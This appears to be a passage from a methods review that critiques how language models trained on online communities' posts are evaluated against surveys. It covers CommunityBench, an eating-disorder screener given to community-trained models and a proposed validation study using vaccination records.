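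Unreliable answers could explain part of this weakness. If each measure has some random error, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Shen and colleagues averaged over many prompts to reduce this error. They had no human ratings of the same scenarios, so it is unclear whether people would be more consistent.

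CommunityBench, Lin and Wei's test with Reddit communities, measures how well models pick a community's favourite comment and how well they write in its style. Across the 17 models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.58. DeepSeek-R1 is the main exception, ranking first in writing but fourth from last in picking favourites. Without it, the correlation is 0.77.

DeepSeek-R1 may have done poorly because Lin and Wei limited every output to 1,024 tokens. The model reasons at length before answering, so it may sometimes have reached the limit before giving an answer. The correlation among the other models may partly reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at most tasks.

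### An eating-disorder questionnaire for six models

Chu and colleagues trained a model on each community's tweets, then gave each model an established screening test for eating disorders, the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

The main score averages five answers, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100. They cover worry about weight, fear of gaining three pounds, the most recent diet, the importance of weight, and feeling fat. Three further criteria indicate a higher risk if met.

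| Community | Weight-concern score | Weight is very important | Afraid of gaining weight | Uses harmful ways to control weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body image | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 13.3 | No | No | No |

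The pro-eating-disorder model has the highest score and the anti-eating-disorder model is tied for the lowest, as Chu and colleagues expected. A random ranking with two communities tied for last would produce this pattern one time in 15, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

The individual answers are less convincing. The pro-eating-disorder model answered that it worries about its weight "a little less" than other people. The keto model answered that it has never been on a diet, though its training tweets are largely about dieting. If it had answered that it was currently on a diet, its score would have been 53.3, higher than the pro-eating-disorder model's 45.0. If both models had given that answer, the pro-eating-disorder model would again have had the higher score, at 58.3. The four lowest scores are within 3.4 points of each other, which is less than the 5 points added by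 moving one step up on the question about worry.

Two entries in the table also conflict with the answers Chu and colleagues report. The anti-eating-disorder model was "moderately afraid" of gaining three pounds, which meets the criterion for fear, but the table lists "No". The keto, body-image and healthy-lifestyle models gave identical answers about harmful ways to control weight, but the table lists "Yes" only for the keto model. Without that "Yes", there is weaker evidence for their warning that the keto community may be a gateway to eating disorders.

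Keeping only the most common answer hides disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of a community's members would choose the lowest option on every question, and the other 40 percent, who could be seriously ill, would choose the highest. The members' average score would be 40, but the most common answers would give a score of 0.

The study also has no scores from the members themselves, so it cannot show whether the model's scores match theirs. Chu and colleagues do not report how Llama-3 answered the questionnaire before training, so readers cannot tell how much the tweets changed its answers. The questionnaire was designed to assess one person's body and behaviour, and researchers have not yet established what it measures when given to a model trained on thousands of people's tweets.

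### Checking text-trained models against surveys

Jiang and colleagues did have human survey answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each party's tweets and had it complete phrases such as "Dr. Fauci is the". A classifier then rated how positive the completions were. With the best of four phrasings, the models identified the party with the higher survey rating 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the keyword search, a difference of about one name in 30. The four phrasings averaged 92.3 percent, slightly below the search, and a researcher without the survey results wouldn't know which phrasing to trust.

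With the best phrasing, 65 to 70 percent of the generated tweets appeared word for word in the training data, so the models were mostly reproducing what partisans had already written. This supports the idea that partisan tweets contain information about survey ratings, but it is weak evidence that a model can predict answers on subjects nobody has tweeted about.

*Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) used comments from five political and three diet forums on Reddit instead of surveys. From these comments, GPT-4o wrote open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions, and the answers it predicted each community would give. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on the open-ended questions and tested them on the multiple-choice ones.

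| Llama 3.1 8B | Political forums | Diet forums |
|---|---|---|
| Told only the forum's name | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers | 60.2% | 69.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o. To check its answers, people who knew the subjects read posts from seven of the forums and answered 10 or 20 of the questions as they thought members would. They agreed with GPT-4o on 50 to 75 percent of the questions, depending on the forum. The lowest agreement was in r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders, where the fine-tuned Llama agreed with GPT-4o on 72.1 percent. The 50 percent is very uncertain because it comes from only ten questions. Still, a model can evidently score well by learning how GPT-4o interprets a community, even where human readers interpret it differently.

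He, Chu and colleagues also tried to ask the members directly by posting the questions in the forums. Moderators immediately removed the posts, and some forums banned the researchers' accounts.

Lin and Wei tested whether learning about online communities helps a model predict real survey answers. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Reddit communities' preferences, then tested it on SocioBench, which measures how well models simulate individual respondents in sociological surveys. The fine-tuned model consistently did better than a model given only a description of the respondent. But on questions about social inequality, it did worse than a model given past statements by people with the same demographic traits.

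The improvement suggests that communities' preferences and survey answers have something in common. But the training data recorded which comments people upvoted, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model that writes like a group also answers like it. The model may also have improved because training gave it practice at choosing among listed options. Lin and Wei could check this by training another copy on the same questions with the preferences shuffled. If that copy improved as much, the communities' views would not explain the improvement.

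### Three explanations for the same disagreement

When posts and survey answers disagree, the survey answers may be false, the people who write most may be unusual, or people may express different views in public from what they privately believe or do. Researchers can't tell from the size of the gap which explanation is correct.

Suppose 30 percent of the members of a vaccine-critical forum say in a survey that they have refused a COVID-19 vaccine, but 60 percent of the forum's posts are by people who claim to have refused one. The situation in each row of the table would produce exactly these figures.

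| Explanation | Members who really refused | Survey | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False survey answers | 60% | Half of those who refused deny it | Accurate |
| Unusual writers | 30% | Accurate | Those who refused write 3.5 times as many posts each as other members |
| Different public expression | 30% | Accurate | Three in seven vaccinated members write as if they had refused, to fit in |

A model that reproduces the posts' 60 percent scores 1, a perfect match, against the posts and 0.74 against the survey, whichever explanation is true. The model is right about what members did only if the survey answers are false. Chu and colleagues assume they are false when they argue for using text, but a gap between posts and answers supports the other two explanations just as well.

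Classifier errors, such as taking vaccinated members' sarcastic posts at face value, could produce the same gap.

In Joseph and colleagues' study, the same people wrote the tweets and answered the survey, so unusual writers can't explain the mismatches between the two. Someone who appeared to support masks on Twitter but opposed them in the survey may have misrepresented their view in either place, changed their mind or written an ambiguous tweet, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

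A private belief may have no single true value. A group member can have mild doubts about vaccines but express strong ones among friends. Whether a model should reproduce the mild doubts or the strong ones depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

### A study that could separate the explanations

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs several measurements of the same people, including one that doesn't depend on what they say. Vaccination would suit such a study because health services keep records of it.

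1. Recruit members who agree to let the researchers see their posts and vaccination records.
2. Collect their posts from the weeks around the survey, so that changes of mind have little effect, and have people label them.
3. Divide the members at random. One half receives a list experiment that includes refusing a vaccine. The other half receives the list without that item and then answers a direct question about it.
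4. Check the direct answers against the records.
5. Repeat the direct question a few weeks later to see how consistent people are, which gives the ceiling for posts and models.

In the example, the three explanations now predict different results.

| Explanation | Direct answers | List experiment | Records | All posts | Posts, each person counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False survey answers | 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
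| Unusual writers | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Different public expression | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |

If the direct question and the list experiment both gave 30 percent but the records showed 60, members would either be deceiving themselves or not trust the list to hide their answers. Of the three measurements, only the records can show which individuals answered falsely.

Such a study would be expensive. In Joseph and colleagues' survey, 14 percent of respondents gave a Twitter name, and of the 15,160 people with valid names, 1,338 had tweeted about vaccines. At those rates, finding 500 people who post about vaccines would require surveying about 40,000 people. With 500 participants, the list experiment would have a margin of error of about 16 points, small enough to detect the 30-point gap in the example but not a 10-point gap. Recruiting inside a forum would cost less, but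 its moderators would have to agree.

People who let researchers see their records probably have less to hide than those who refuse, so the study would tend to underestimate how often people answer falsely. Researchers could also ask the direct question to those who refuse, which would show whether they answer differently but not whether they answer truthfully.

The researchers could then test models trained on posts by other members of the forum. Each model would write posts and answer the direct question. They would compare the model's posts with the participants' posts, and its answers with the direct answers, the list estimate and the records. If the direct answers were false, a model could match the records and still score poorly in an ordinary survey-based evaluation.

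To test whether text-based and survey-based evaluation measure the same thing, we need to compare many models and check whether those that write more like a group's members also answer survey questions more like them. Even the 17 models in CommunityBench are too few for a precise answer. With 17 models, a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.83.
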